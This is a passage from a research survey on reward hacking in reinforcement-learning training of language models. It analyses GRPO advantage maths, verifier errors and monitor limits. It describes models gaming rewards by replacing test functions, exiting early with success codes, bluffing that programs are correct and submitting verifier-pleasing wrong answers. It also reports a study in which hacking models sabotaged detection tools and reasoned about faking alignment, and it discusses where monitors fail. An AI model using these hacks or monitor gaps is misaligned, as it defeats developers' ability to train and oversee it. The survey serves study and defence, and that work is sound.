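Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with three tests each, and deliberately inverted the test results for a randomly chosen share of the groups. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the final score was within one percentage point of the score without inversion, and with 30% it was within about two. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially when 40% or more of the groups were inverted.

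Inverting the rewards of a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the original, or 60% of it at p = 0.2. At that rate, the updates are noisier and their average is smaller, but it still points in the right direction.

Reward errors did more harm when they hit single rollouts than when they hit whole groups. Qwen3-8B ended at 86.3% when the rewards of 10% of rollouts were inverted at random, compared with 88.3% when the same share of whole groups was inverted and 88.4% without errors. The difference probably arises in zero-variance groups. Inverting a whole all-pass group turns it into an all-fail group, which still gives no update. But if each of eight passing rollouts has a 10% chance of inversion, 57% of all-pass groups become mixed, and GRPO then penalises the correct responses whose rewards were inverted.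 If one of the eight is inverted, that response gets an advantage of −2.65. The size of the difference is uncertain because only two runs used single-rollout errors.

Plesner and colleagues drew new verifier errors at random each time a prompt came up. A wrong program that passed once by luck would probably fail the next time, so the policy had nothing to learn from it. They note that their controlled experiments do not cover a verifier that consistently passes certain wrong programs.

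#### Errors that repeat

Zhang tested persistent errors that nobody had added deliberately. MBPP's own tests are weak, and a wrong program that passes them once will pass every time. One condition used these tests for the reward, and the other replaced them with about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems, with five runs of 400 steps per condition, and registered the main predictions before the experiment.

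The weak tests rewarded wrong code and inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. A manual audit confirmed real bugs in about 48% of the 2,821 rewarded programs in this model's runs that failed the stricter tests. But the policy did not learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones stayed level from the first steps, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. On new problems, the policy trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the weak tests, with an upper bound of 0.75. Two other small models gave similar results.

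These findings also affect the earlier experiment, because the verifier that Plesner and colleagues treat as error-free consists of the same three MBPP tests that Zhang found to be leaky. So their baseline already contained persistent errors, and they scored the trained models with the same kind of tests.

A policy therefore needs more than a persistent error to learn a hack. The bugs that passed the weak tests were ordinary mistakes that the untrained model already made. The 55 programs in the largest group were all different. Each passed because of a gap in one problem's tests, so reinforcing it taught the policy nothing that would help on the next problem. A replacement for `run_tests()`, by contrast, works on every problem in the LeetCode environment.

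| Verifier error | Same response always passes? | One method works on many prompts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inversions (Plesner and colleagues) | No | No | Little loss at up to 20% |
| Weak MBPP tests (Zhang) | Yes | No | Wrong code rewarded, no growth |
| Lists accepted as rules (Helff and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Hacking grew from about step 250 |
| Replaceable test function (Wong and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | All ten runs hacked |

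The pattern in the table comes from different models and tasks. Zhang's models were the smallest, at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim beyond models of that size and short training. A larger policy might recognise which kinds of problem tend to have weak tests and write programs that exploit them. Egashira and colleagues (2026), whose arithmetic experiments Zhang cites, found that systematic false acceptances can stall or collapse training, and that the damage depends on the pattern of the errors rather than their overall rate.

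#### When a safe answer pays more than an honest attempt

A policy can also game a reward without producing anything that looks like an exploit. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether a program is correct. A policy that answers "buggy" must also give an input, and earns a reward of r if the program fails on it. A policy that answers "correct" always earns a reward of b, because no test can prove a program correct. The policy can therefore earn b on a buggy program by falsely answering "correct".

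If the policy's counterexamples work with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b. In a group that contains both, GRPO reinforces the one that earns more. Honesty should therefore survive when

**pr / b > 1**

A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B found a valid counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts. The model can also bluff by answering "correct" for a faulty program. If the reward is 1 for either a valid counterexample or a bluff, the expected reward for attempting a counterexample is 0.735 times the reward for bluffing, and the policy should learn to bluff. If the reward for a valid counterexample is 1.5, this ratio rises to 1.10 and the policy should stay honest. Across seven conditions, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in bluffing. The full rule has another term for the correct programs in the training data. Since "correct" is the right answer for those programs,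 they also push the policy towards that answer, so runs just above the threshold first became less honest and then recovered.

A second experiment shows why the average reward is not enough to predict the outcome. It used logic puzzles with the same structure and compared two ways of rewarding honest attempts. A checker rewarded only valid attempts, while a lottery rewarded attempts at random, regardless of validity. The lottery's rate matched the untrained model's success rate, so both methods gave the same average reward at the start. At a ratio of 0.95, just below the threshold, all four runs with the checker recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, and all the lottery runs collapsed. The policy could increase its reward by getting better at honest attempts only with the checker, so bluffing continued to yield more reward in the lottery runs.

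Random rewards were harmful here because they applied only to honest attempts, while the bluff was always rewarded. In the experiment by Plesner and colleagues, random reward errors were nearly harmless because they affected every kind of response equally, so correct responses still received more reward on average.

The reward for honesty can also be set too high. At a ratio of 3, two code models learned to report nonexistent bugs and labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. These experiments used models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov note that this division moves the threshold.

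### What hacking can generalise to

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked for effects broader than transfer from one way of passing tests to another. They gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, either through additional training on synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it on production coding environments from Anthropic that were vulnerable to those hacks. One hack ended the program before a test could fail, with an exit code that signals success. Another returned an object that evaluates as equal to any expected value.

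The model learned to hack, and at about the same time it began to do worse on evaluations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about appearing aligned while hiding other aims. Khalifa and colleagues also list cooperation with malicious users among the behaviours that emerged. Later safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still showed misaligned behaviour in agentic tasks, where it acts through tools.

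Whether hacking leads to broader misalignment seems to depend on how the model interprets it. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the model still hacked, but the broader misalignment largely disappeared. If this explanation is right, the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment should not have the same effect, because they were unintentional mistakes that happened to pass. Zhang makes this distinction but did not test it.

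The main limit of the Anthropic result is that the researchers gave the model documents describing the hacks beforehand. This made hacking appear sooner and more often than it might have otherwise, and the documents could have influenced how the model understood its own behaviour. Wong and colleagues designed their environments to avoid such priming, but they measured only hacking and task performance, so their experiments cannot show whether unprimed hacking also leads to sabotage.

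Other studies support parts of the result. Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of hacking in harmless tasks and reported misaligned behaviour elsewhere, but they trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and most of their examples were deliberate hacks. Denison and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on simple forms of gaming went on to more complex ones. Beigi and colleagues (2026), whose work Zhang describes, planted exploits much like Anthropic's and then switched to a reward that hacks could not earn. The hack rate fell to 3%, but the model kept the ability to hack.

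## How does a gamed response spread through the training groups?

Suppose a policy makes sixteen attempts at a programming problem that is too hard for it. If all sixteen fail, the group's rewards have zero variance and the policy learns nothing from them. But if one attempt replaces the test function, as policies learned to do in the LeetCode environment of Wong and colleagues, the verifier accepts that attempt and rejects the other fifteen. All of the variance in the group's rewards then comes from the hack.

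*Audit Where Hacks Pay* gives the advantage of an accepted rollout when k of the K rollouts in a group pass:

**advantage of a pass = √((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk))**

The expression above comes from the usual GRPO formula with the unbiased standard deviation. The formula divides a pass's distance above the group mean, (K − k)/K, by the standard deviation, √(k(K − k) / (K(K − 1))). The table applies the expression to groups of sixteen.

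| Passes out of 16 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Sum over the passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.75 | −0.25 | 3.75 |
| 2 | +2.56 | −0.37 | 5.12 |
| 4 | +1.68 | −0.56 | 6.71 |
| 8 | +0.97 | −0.97 | 7.75 |
| 12 | +0.56 | −1.68 | 6.71 |
| 15 | +0.25 | −3.75 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 0 | no failures | 0 |

A hack that is the only rollout in its group to pass gets the largest push, because its reward is far above the near-zero group mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation of only 0.25 quadruples that difference. As more rollouts pass, the mean rises and each passing rollout gets a smaller push. The total push on passing rollouts still grows until half the group passes, because more rollouts receive it. This total rises and falls with the group's standard deviation, the multiplier that Bay and Yearick derived.

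The count k includes correct programs as well as hacks. A hack that shares its group with seven correct programs gets an advantage of +0.97, about a quarter of what it would get if every other rollout failed. Training therefore reinforces a hack most strongly on hard problems, where few other rollouts pass. The formula assumes that all failures earn the same reward. In the LeetCode environment, code that does not compile earns less than code that compiles but fails, so the exact values differ there.

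A rare hack can still take a long time to spread. Suppose a policy has only two responses to a prompt, a hack with probability 1% and a failure with probability 99%. Only 15% of groups of sixteen then contain a hack. When one appears, a step with a learning rate of 1 raises the hack's probability from 1% to 1.26%. Once the hack reaches 50%, nearly every group contains both responses, and an evenly split group raises it to 62% in one step. Hacking can therefore stay near zero for many steps and then rise abruptly without any change to the training.

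### When hacks gain on correct responses

A hack and a correct response in the same group receive the same advantage, so the rewards do not determine which of them gains more. Moya and colleagues derive what does, for training that follows the exact average gradient of the verifier's reward. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average scores (gradients of the log-probability) of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses, and let q be the hacked share. The hacked share grows exactly when

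**(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0**

The term with q is the hack bias. Hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so this term is never negative, and it grows with q if the scores stay the same. The other term, the correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. If it is negative, it works against the hack bias and can outweigh it.

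Suppose a policy has one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, each with its own parameter. The leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so q, the hacked share of accepted responses, grows only if it is already above one half. Now suppose there are ten similar problems. Each needs its own solution, but the same hack works on all ten and depends on one shared parameter. The leakage is then −0.1 and the hack bias is 1.1q, so the hacked share grows once it exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

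The example suggests why a replacement test function can start out rare and become dominant, while the unrelated bugs in Zhang's experiment did not spread. The example exaggerates the contrast, because a language model that learns to solve one problem usually gets better at others too.

A growing hacked share does not necessarily mean that the policy gives fewer correct responses. Correctness falls only when the shift towards hacks costs more than the rise in acceptance gains. With p for the acceptance rate and a dot for the rate of change, Moya and colleagues write this as

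**p q̇ > (1 − q) ṗ**

One simulation of this spread used small policies that initially had two thirds of their responses accepted. With an initial hacked share of 50%, correctness fell from the start. With 30%, it rose and then fell, and with 10%, it rose until the simulation ended. An early improvement in correctness therefore may not last.

### A language model that copies a wrong hint

Moya and colleagues also tested the prediction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model. The policy receives six digits and a table that replaces each digit with two others, and it must write the resulting twelve digits. The verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt includes a hint in which the last two digits are right and at least one of the others is wrong, so a policy that copies the hint earns the full reward for a wrong answer.

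The model first imitated a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. It then went through 20 rounds of GRPO, each with two prompts and eight responses per prompt. The table shows results on new prompts, averaged over five runs.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacked share of accepted responses | 56.2% | 97.8% |

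All five runs moved in the same direction. A different mixture of examples gave the same pattern, and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. The reward was almost perfect, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the drop.

The experiment shows that ordinary GRPO updates, not just the idealised training in the theory, can produce the decline. It does not show how a rare hack gets started, because the researchers had already taught the model to copy the hint, and hacks were already the majority of accepted responses in both mixtures. They also note that the two mixtures differed in more than the initial hacked share, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect.

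### When honest attempts earn too little

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tracked hacking from the first training step. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models could rewrite the test function, but the prompt did not ask them to. The rewards were the same as in Wong and colleagues' environment.

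The models began to rewrite the tests immediately, but most attempts failed because the new tests still compared outputs with expected values, and the models' programs could not pass them. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the comparisons with print statements. This version always passed and soon dominated. The pattern appeared in five runs of each model.

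Wu and Tang attribute the return to hacking to a shortage of reward for correct programs, and they tested this by varying how much of that reward the models received. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept finding correct solutions and never went back to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved fewer problems and did go back. They then limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. The second test is stronger because it reduces the reinforcement of correct programs without making the problems harder.

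Wu and Tang also suggest that the period of honest attempts improved the later hacks by teaching the models what a passable output looks like. Their experiments do not test this, and the way GRPO assigns advantages offers a simpler explanation. A rewrite that fails its own tests gets the same reward as any other failure, so GRPO makes it less likely whenever its group contains a pass. A rewrite that contains only print statements always passes. If one rollout produces such a rewrite and the rest of its group fails, it receives the largest advantage possible in a group of that size.

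### When every rollout passes by the same hack

If a hack spreads until all sixteen rollouts use it, the group has zero variance again. The verifier's reward then keeps the policy hacking, because a correct program would earn no more than the hacks around it and an honest attempt that failed would be strongly penalised. As the only failure in its group, that attempt would get an advantage of −3.75, while each hack would get +0.25.

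The runs of Moya and colleagues ended close to this state. Their program skips the update when every advantage in a batch is zero. At an acceptance rate of 99.4%, about nine in ten batches of sixteen responses would contain no failure if all prompts were equally easy to pass. The runs had no KL penalty, so nothing in those batches could pull the policy back towards its starting point.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* reports that, in the LeetCode environment, a policy that hacked in 24% of its rollouts reached 53% within 40 further steps without intervention. In other runs, an audit caught some hacks but gave them only the reward of an ordinary failure, and hacking continued to spread. As it spread, the share of hacks in groups where at least 12 of the 16 rollouts passed rose from about half to over 80%. Hacks in such groups have small advantages, so each one contributes little to the update once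 hacking is widespread.

The habit of replacing the tests can spread to more responses than are counted as hacks. In three runs where audits failed to stop it, 84% to 95% of late responses defined their own test function, while 36% to 52% were counted as hacks. A response that replaces the tests but also solves the problem is not counted as a hack, yet its advantage still reinforces the tokens that replace the tests.

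### How remedies for zero-variance groups would treat a hack

Two remedies for zero-variance groups change how a hack spreads. Dynamic sampling replaces these groups with mixed ones, and Sign advantages give every pass +1 and every failure −1. The following is a deduction from the formulas, not an experimental result.

| Group of 16 | GRPO | Dynamic sampling | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 failures | no update | draws another group | each failure −1 |
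| 1 hack, 15 failures | hack +3.75, failures −0.25 | as GRPO | hack +1, failures −1 |
| 8 hacks, 8 failures | hacks +0.97, failures −0.97 | as GRPO | hacks +1, failures −1 |
| 15 hacks, 1 failure | hacks +0.25, failure −3.75 | as GRPO | hacks +1, failure −1 |
| 16 hacks | no update | draws another group | each hack +1 |

Dynamic sampling puts more examples of a rare hack into each update. Suppose 90% of groups fail completely, 8% are mixed because of a correct program, and 2% are mixed because of a hack. An ordinary batch of sixteen groups contains 0.32 groups with a hack on average. Dynamic sampling generates about 160 groups to find sixteen mixed ones, and 3.2 of those contain a hack. The policy learns the hack in fewer updates, though not from fewer rollouts. Correct programs increase in the same proportion, so dynamic sampling does not favour hacks over them.

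Late in training, dynamic sampling discards groups in which every rollout hacks and replaces them with groups in which some rollouts still fail. If most passes are hacks by then, training on these groups reinforces hacking on prompts where the policy does not yet hack reliably.

Sign slows the early spread of hacks. In the earlier example with two responses, when only one rollout in the group hacks, the hack's probability rises from 1% to 1.07% instead of 1.26%. When every rollout in a group fails, Sign lowers the probability of those failures, which raises the probability of other responses, including hacks. The larger difference comes at the end, when all sixteen rollouts hack. GRPO then stops updating the policy, but Sign still gives each rollout +1. If a group contains both hacks and correct programs and all of them pass, these equal updates cancel on average, leaving random drift that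 can eliminate the rarer kind.

Neither method uses information about whether a pass is genuine, so developers should check what the passing rollouts contain before adopting either one to recover wasted groups.

### When a small bonus supplies all the variance

A small side reward, for example for correct formatting or for progress towards a goal, can break the tie in an all-fail group, just as a hack that fools the verifier can. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the small reward as much weight as a large one.

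Let every rollout in the group have the same task reward, and let rollout i also earn a bonus λsᵢ, where λ is the coefficient that is supposed to keep the bonus small. The advantage is

**(λsᵢ − λs̄) / (λσ_s) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ_s**

where s̄ is the mean of s in the group and σ_s is its standard deviation. The coefficient cancels. If four failed attempts earn bonuses of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Bonuses a tenth of that size give the same advantages. If one of the four attempts had succeeded and earned 10, the bonuses would have changed the advantages of the failures by only about 0.01.

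Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, examined the consequences in 74 training runs, most of them in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks. The agent earned a reward of 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. It also had to predict features of what it would see next, such as its location, and a program checked the predictions. At each step, the agent earned a bonus of 0.1 times the improvement in its prediction score since the previous step. These bonuses could total at most 0.1 per game, a hundredth of the reward for success.

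Every run that kept this bonus and GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed, except runs in a synthetic game where the agents hardly ever succeeded anyway. The eleven collapsed runs covered three sizes of the open model Qwen3 and several coefficients and group sizes. The ALFWorld agents ended with nearly perfect predictions and a success rate of about zero. Wang replayed one of them and found that it visited 1.25 locations per game, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent, and that 93% of its actions repeated the previous one. An agent that stays in one place can predict what it will see. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that avoids surprise would not shut itself in a dark room.

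The measured advantages did not scale with the bonus coefficient, as expected if it cancels. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages in all-fail groups were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three runs collapsed. These advantages could exceed the limit for a group of four because Wang's software normalises over every step of all four games, up to 200 values at once. The coefficient cancels only while the bonus accounts for most of the spread in rewards. The runs also had a small penalty for invalid actions, so a bonus far below that penalty would no longer control the update.

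The collapse reinforced itself because the agent succeeded less often as it concentrated on predictable situations, so more groups failed completely and the bonus determined more of the updates. The share of all-fail groups rose to 100% in two runs where Wang logged it. Once the predictions were perfect and could not improve further, the bonus also became the same for every rollout, so the groups had zero variance again. Wang resumed one collapsed run without dividing by the standard deviation, but the agent failed every evaluation over the next 50 steps.

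#### Removing the normalisation

Omitting that division from the beginning prevented the collapse. The table shows Qwen3-4B's success rates in single runs with the same random seed. The middle column averages the last six checks during training, and the right-hand column comes from a separate test of 140 games.

| Training | End of training | 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the bonus | 49.5% | 42.9% |
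| GRPO with the bonus | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Bonus, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No bonus, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Bonus, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Random bonus with a similar spread | 23.4% | not given |

The first three rows are strong evidence that the division caused the collapse, because nothing else differs between the second and third. The agent did at least as well without the bonus. Wang found the same dependence on the division in other algorithms. One variant that kept the division within groups collapsed, while PPO and two methods that do not divide by a group's standard deviation did not.

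Dropping the all-fail groups also prevented the collapse. Wang calls this a partial rescue because the success rate at the end of training was 10 points below that of GRPO without the bonus. In the test of 140 games the gap was only 2 points, well within the margin of error, so the filter may have removed nearly all the harm. Dynamic sampling can have the same effect only if it drops groups with equal task rewards. If it checks the total reward instead, it keeps all-fail groups because the bonus makes their rewards differ. A count of zero-variance groups based on the total reward misses them for the same reason.

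#### Wang's early-warning rule

Wang also proposes a rule that raises an alarm when the policy's entropy has declined, its predictions are at least 95% accurate, and its games last at least 95% of the maximum length. Low entropy alone was misleading, because successful agents also became more certain of their actions. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and then applied the rule to fourteen others. It raised alarms 73, 53 and 13 steps before the three collapses in those runs, and one alarm in the eleven runs that looked healthy.

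Three collapses are too few to estimate how reliable the rule is, and all three were variations on the same ALFWorld experiment. Two of the healthy runs had also helped motivate the rule. Its conditions are specific to agents that earn rewards for predictions, so developers who use other side rewards would have to find equivalent conditions.

The study is a single-author preprint. Most conditions were run only once, all the main comparisons use Qwen3 models, and each training step used only about a quarter of the usual number of games. In its favour, Wang registered the main predictions before the runs finished and reports those that failed. The collapse also occurred in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The cancellation of the coefficient follows from GRPO's formula and needs no experiment to establish it, but it is unknown how often the cancellation ruins runs with other models and bonuses.

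### Noise in fine-grained rewards

The same division amplifies a reward model's noise when the answers in a group are almost equally good, as in the earlier example with scores of 0.700 and 0.701. For this reason, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left out the division in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*.

Random noise favours no particular kind of answer, so its effects partly cancel over many groups, while those of a consistent preference do not. If the reward model slightly overrates long answers, the division gives length full weight in every group where the answers are otherwise equal. Wang's two bonuses differed in this way. With the random bonus, which the agent could not influence, the success rate fell by 26 points but never settled at zero. The prediction bonus, which the agent could learn to earn, brought the success rate down to zero and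 kept it there.

### Adding several rewards together

Side rewards can displace the main task even without the division. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied training that combines a reward for correctness with one that is easier to earn, such as a reward for answers under 200 tokens. When they asked a model trained this way for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, it replied in eight tokens with just "1", but the correct answer is 4.

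Both rewards in this example measure what they should, but adding them causes the problem. A short wrong answer and a long correct one each earn 1 point. In a group of only these two kinds, every rollout has the same total, so GRPO does not reinforce the correct ones. In other groups, short answers have the advantage because the policy can produce them every time, while attempts at a correct answer sometimes fail.

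Li and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy that chooses between doing nothing, pursuing the easy reward and pursuing the main one. The easy strategy always earns the easy reward and has a probability η of also earning the main reward. The main strategy has the same probability η of earning both. Otherwise it earns the main reward with probability ρ and nothing the rest of the time. If the two rewards are simply added and each is worth 1, the easy strategy's lead in average reward is

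**(1 − η)(1 − ρ)**

This is positive unless one of the probabilities is 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the easy strategy averages 1.10 points and the main one 1.01. The easy strategy scores only 0.09 points higher, but it is correct 10% of the time, compared with 91% for the main one. Under GRPO's average update, the policy always ends up with the easy strategy, even if it starts out choosing the main one more often. The proof ignores the randomness of real groups and allows only three choices, so it shows a pressure toward the easy strategy but does not establish how every run will end.

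Normalising each reward separately before adding them does not solve the problem, because it still gives them equal weight. Li and colleagues report that this method collapsed in the same way. Wang tested a related version that limited the separately normalised prediction bonus to a small contribution. It avoided the collapse but reached 28% and 32% in two runs of the 140-game test, compared with 43% and 41% without the bonus. Li and colleagues also found that reducing the weight of the easy reward was unreliable. It delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

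Their own method, Trust-Anchored Gating, gives the side reward only if the response also earns the main one. A short wrong answer then scores 0, a long correct answer scores 1, and a short correct answer scores more than 1. To choose the main reward, the method trains briefly on each reward alone and selects the one that changes the policy least. Qwen3-4B, trained this way with brevity as the side reward, solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the two rewards were added together. With gating, its responses were also 44% shorter than after training for correctness alone.

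Multiplying rewards has a similar effect. Li, Zhang and colleagues multiply the quality of each response by a measure of how much it differs from the others in its group, so a wrong mathematical answer with a quality of 0 gets no reward for being unusual. With either method, a group in which every answer is wrong has zero variance again, so the side reward cannot determine the update.

All-pass groups are still vulnerable, because again only the side reward differs between their rollouts. This is harmless if the answers are correct and the side reward only favors the shorter ones. But if the verifier has accepted a group of hacks, those hacks also pass the gate, and the policy learns to produce the shortest one.

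## Can the training record reveal that a reward is being gamed?

Moya and colleagues prove that no search of a training run's record, however complete, can be guaranteed to reveal reward hacking without some further knowledge of what a correct response is. The record contains the run's prompts, responses and rewards, along with the probabilities and gradients computed from them.

### Two definitions of correctness, one record

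The proof assumes a verifier that never changes during training and accepts every correct response. Any response it rejects is therefore wrong, but one it accepts may be correct or a hack. Many definitions of correctness are consistent with such a verifier, including one under which every accepted response is correct and others under which some are hacks.

Suppose a developer trains the same policy twice, with the same starting parameters and the same random numbers. Every accepted response is correct in run A, but some are hacks in run B. Both runs draw the same first prompt and sample the same responses. The verifier applies the same rule and returns the same rewards, so the optimiser makes the same update and the next step starts from identical policies. The same is true of every later step, so the two training records are identical.

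A monitor that uses only the record must therefore give the same result for both runs. It is wrong about run A if it raises an alarm and wrong about run B if it doesn't. Randomness in the training or the monitor does not help, because an alarm is still as likely when no hacks exist as when they do. Unlike the growth condition in the previous section, this argument does not require exact gradients, so it also applies to ordinary GRPO.

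Even if we know that some accepted responses are hacks, we can't tell from the training record which ones. If we swap the labels in any definition that divides accepted responses into correct ones and hacks, the new definition fits the verifier equally well and produces the same record. A monitor's guess about any accepted response is right under one definition and wrong under the other, so its error rates under the two definitions add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

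The same swap limits what training can do about hacks. Moya and colleagues ask for an adjustment that makes hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely. An update that does this under one definition makes correct responses less likely under the swapped definition, so no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee success under every definition.

The KL penalty is one such adjustment. Moya and colleagues show that it limits how far the probability of a hack can move from its value under the reference model:

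**|P(hack) − P_ref(hack)| ≤ √(K/2)**

K is the KL divergence of whole responses from the reference. If training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient, K cannot exceed (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the initial acceptance rate and β is the penalty's coefficient. With p₀ = 30% and β = 0.04, the limit on K is 17.5, which gives a bound of 2.96 on the change in probability. This bound rules nothing out, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. Lowering the bound to 10 percentage points would require keeping K below 0.02, which would also prevent most useful learning.

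Moya and colleagues illustrate the detection result with a contextual bandit, a small simulation in which the policy receives a context, makes one choice and gets a reward. They scored one training process under two definitions of correctness. When every accepted choice counted as correct, correctness equalled the acceptance rate and rose with it. When some accepted choices counted as hacks, the correctness curve was different, although every prompt, choice and reward was the same.

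### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a very demanding guarantee, one that holds for every definition of correctness compatible with the verifier. Some of those definitions are absurd. In the date-counting example from the first section, the verifier accepted both a correct program and a lookup table. Under one compatible definition, the program is correct and the table is a hack. Under another, the reverse is true, and under a third, an accepted program is correct if it has an even number of characters. Anyone who understands the prompt can dismiss the last two.

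This reader has no extra data, since the prompt and the lookup table are both in the record, but does understand what the prompt asks for. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge can rule out the definitions their proof depends on, and that a monitor may succeed on a particular task. Monitoring can therefore still be useful, but their result shows that every monitor that works relies on some assumption about correctness, and that its verdicts are only as reliable as that assumption.

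The proof still holds if the verifier also rejects some correct responses, because even more definitions of correctness then fit the record. New tests or an audit of the responses add information about correctness that a longer log from the same verifier would not contain.

### Language models that read transcripts

The most direct way to bring in an understanding of the task is to have a language model read the prompt and the response. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *RH-Detect*. They combined eleven public datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 entries. Their main comparison used 5,021 responses from six of the datasets, and about half of these responses were hacks. Six models without special training read each transcript and estimated the probability that it showed reward hacking. They were not given the label or the dataset's name.

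AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean response, so guessing gives 0.5. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean responses that the model scored at 50% or more. The last two columns separate MALT and Patronus TRACE, two datasets of agents that make many tool calls, from the other four datasets.

| Model | AUROC | False alarms | Accuracy | Accuracy, tool-use datasets | Accuracy, other datasets |
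|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 93.1% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 93.4% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (without MALT) | 0.960 | 9.4% | 91.7% | not given | not given |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 86.1% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 75.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

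Four of the five models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the tool-use datasets, mainly because the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. These datasets have long transcripts, but their tasks, kinds of hack and labelling also differ, so length may not be the cause.

Even the best-scoring model would raise many false alarms early in training, when hacks are rare. Gemini's figures imply that it caught about 89% of the hacks. If 1% of 10,000 rollouts were hacks, it would flag 89 of the 100 hacks and about 218 of the 9,900 clean rollouts, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct. The same number of rollouts without hacks would produce about 220 flags, so a developer might notice the increase to about 307, provided the false-alarm rate stayed the same as the policy changed.

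Quan and colleagues took their labels from the original datasets. Four of the six datasets, which supply 85% of the responses, contain hacks that researchers prompted models to write. Of these four, one had its labels checked by people, two by language models, and one by nobody. People also reviewed the MALT labels.

The sixth dataset, Countdown-Code, uses a fixed rule that labels a response as a hack if its edited test file no longer checks which numbers the solution used. This rule would label a response that only changed the target number as clean, although the 3-billion-parameter policy of Khalifa and colleagues hacked in that way. Finished models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote most of the benchmark's responses, so its results do not show how well a monitor detects a policy's hacks as they change during training.

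Training a monitor on known hacks can improve or worsen its detection of unfamiliar ones. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on five of the six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on *School of Reward Hacks*, a set of short writing and coding tasks, it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. When the training data included all six datasets, the AUROC on new prompts was 0.997. Much of that score probably comes from learning patterns specific to each dataset, which would help little in detecting a new kind of hack.

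### Cutting the reasoning short

A transcript monitor can miss reward hacking when the written reasoning looks honest. In one example from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), the policy had to count the ways to arrange seven books. It wrote an ordinary calculation ending in 115,200, then submitted −115,200 because the verifier accepted any negative number.

TRACE, a method unrelated to the Patronus dataset of the same name, assumes that hacking the reward takes less work than doing the task. It cuts off the policy's reasoning at several points and forces an answer at each. For mathematics, it samples five answers per point and records the fraction that the verifier accepts. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of this fraction against the share of the reasoning kept.

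Suppose an honest solution gives acceptance rates of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 when the policy keeps 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.275. If a hack gives 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, the area is 0.925. TRACE uses this area as the response's score and flags the response if the score is above the average for the policy before reinforcement learning.

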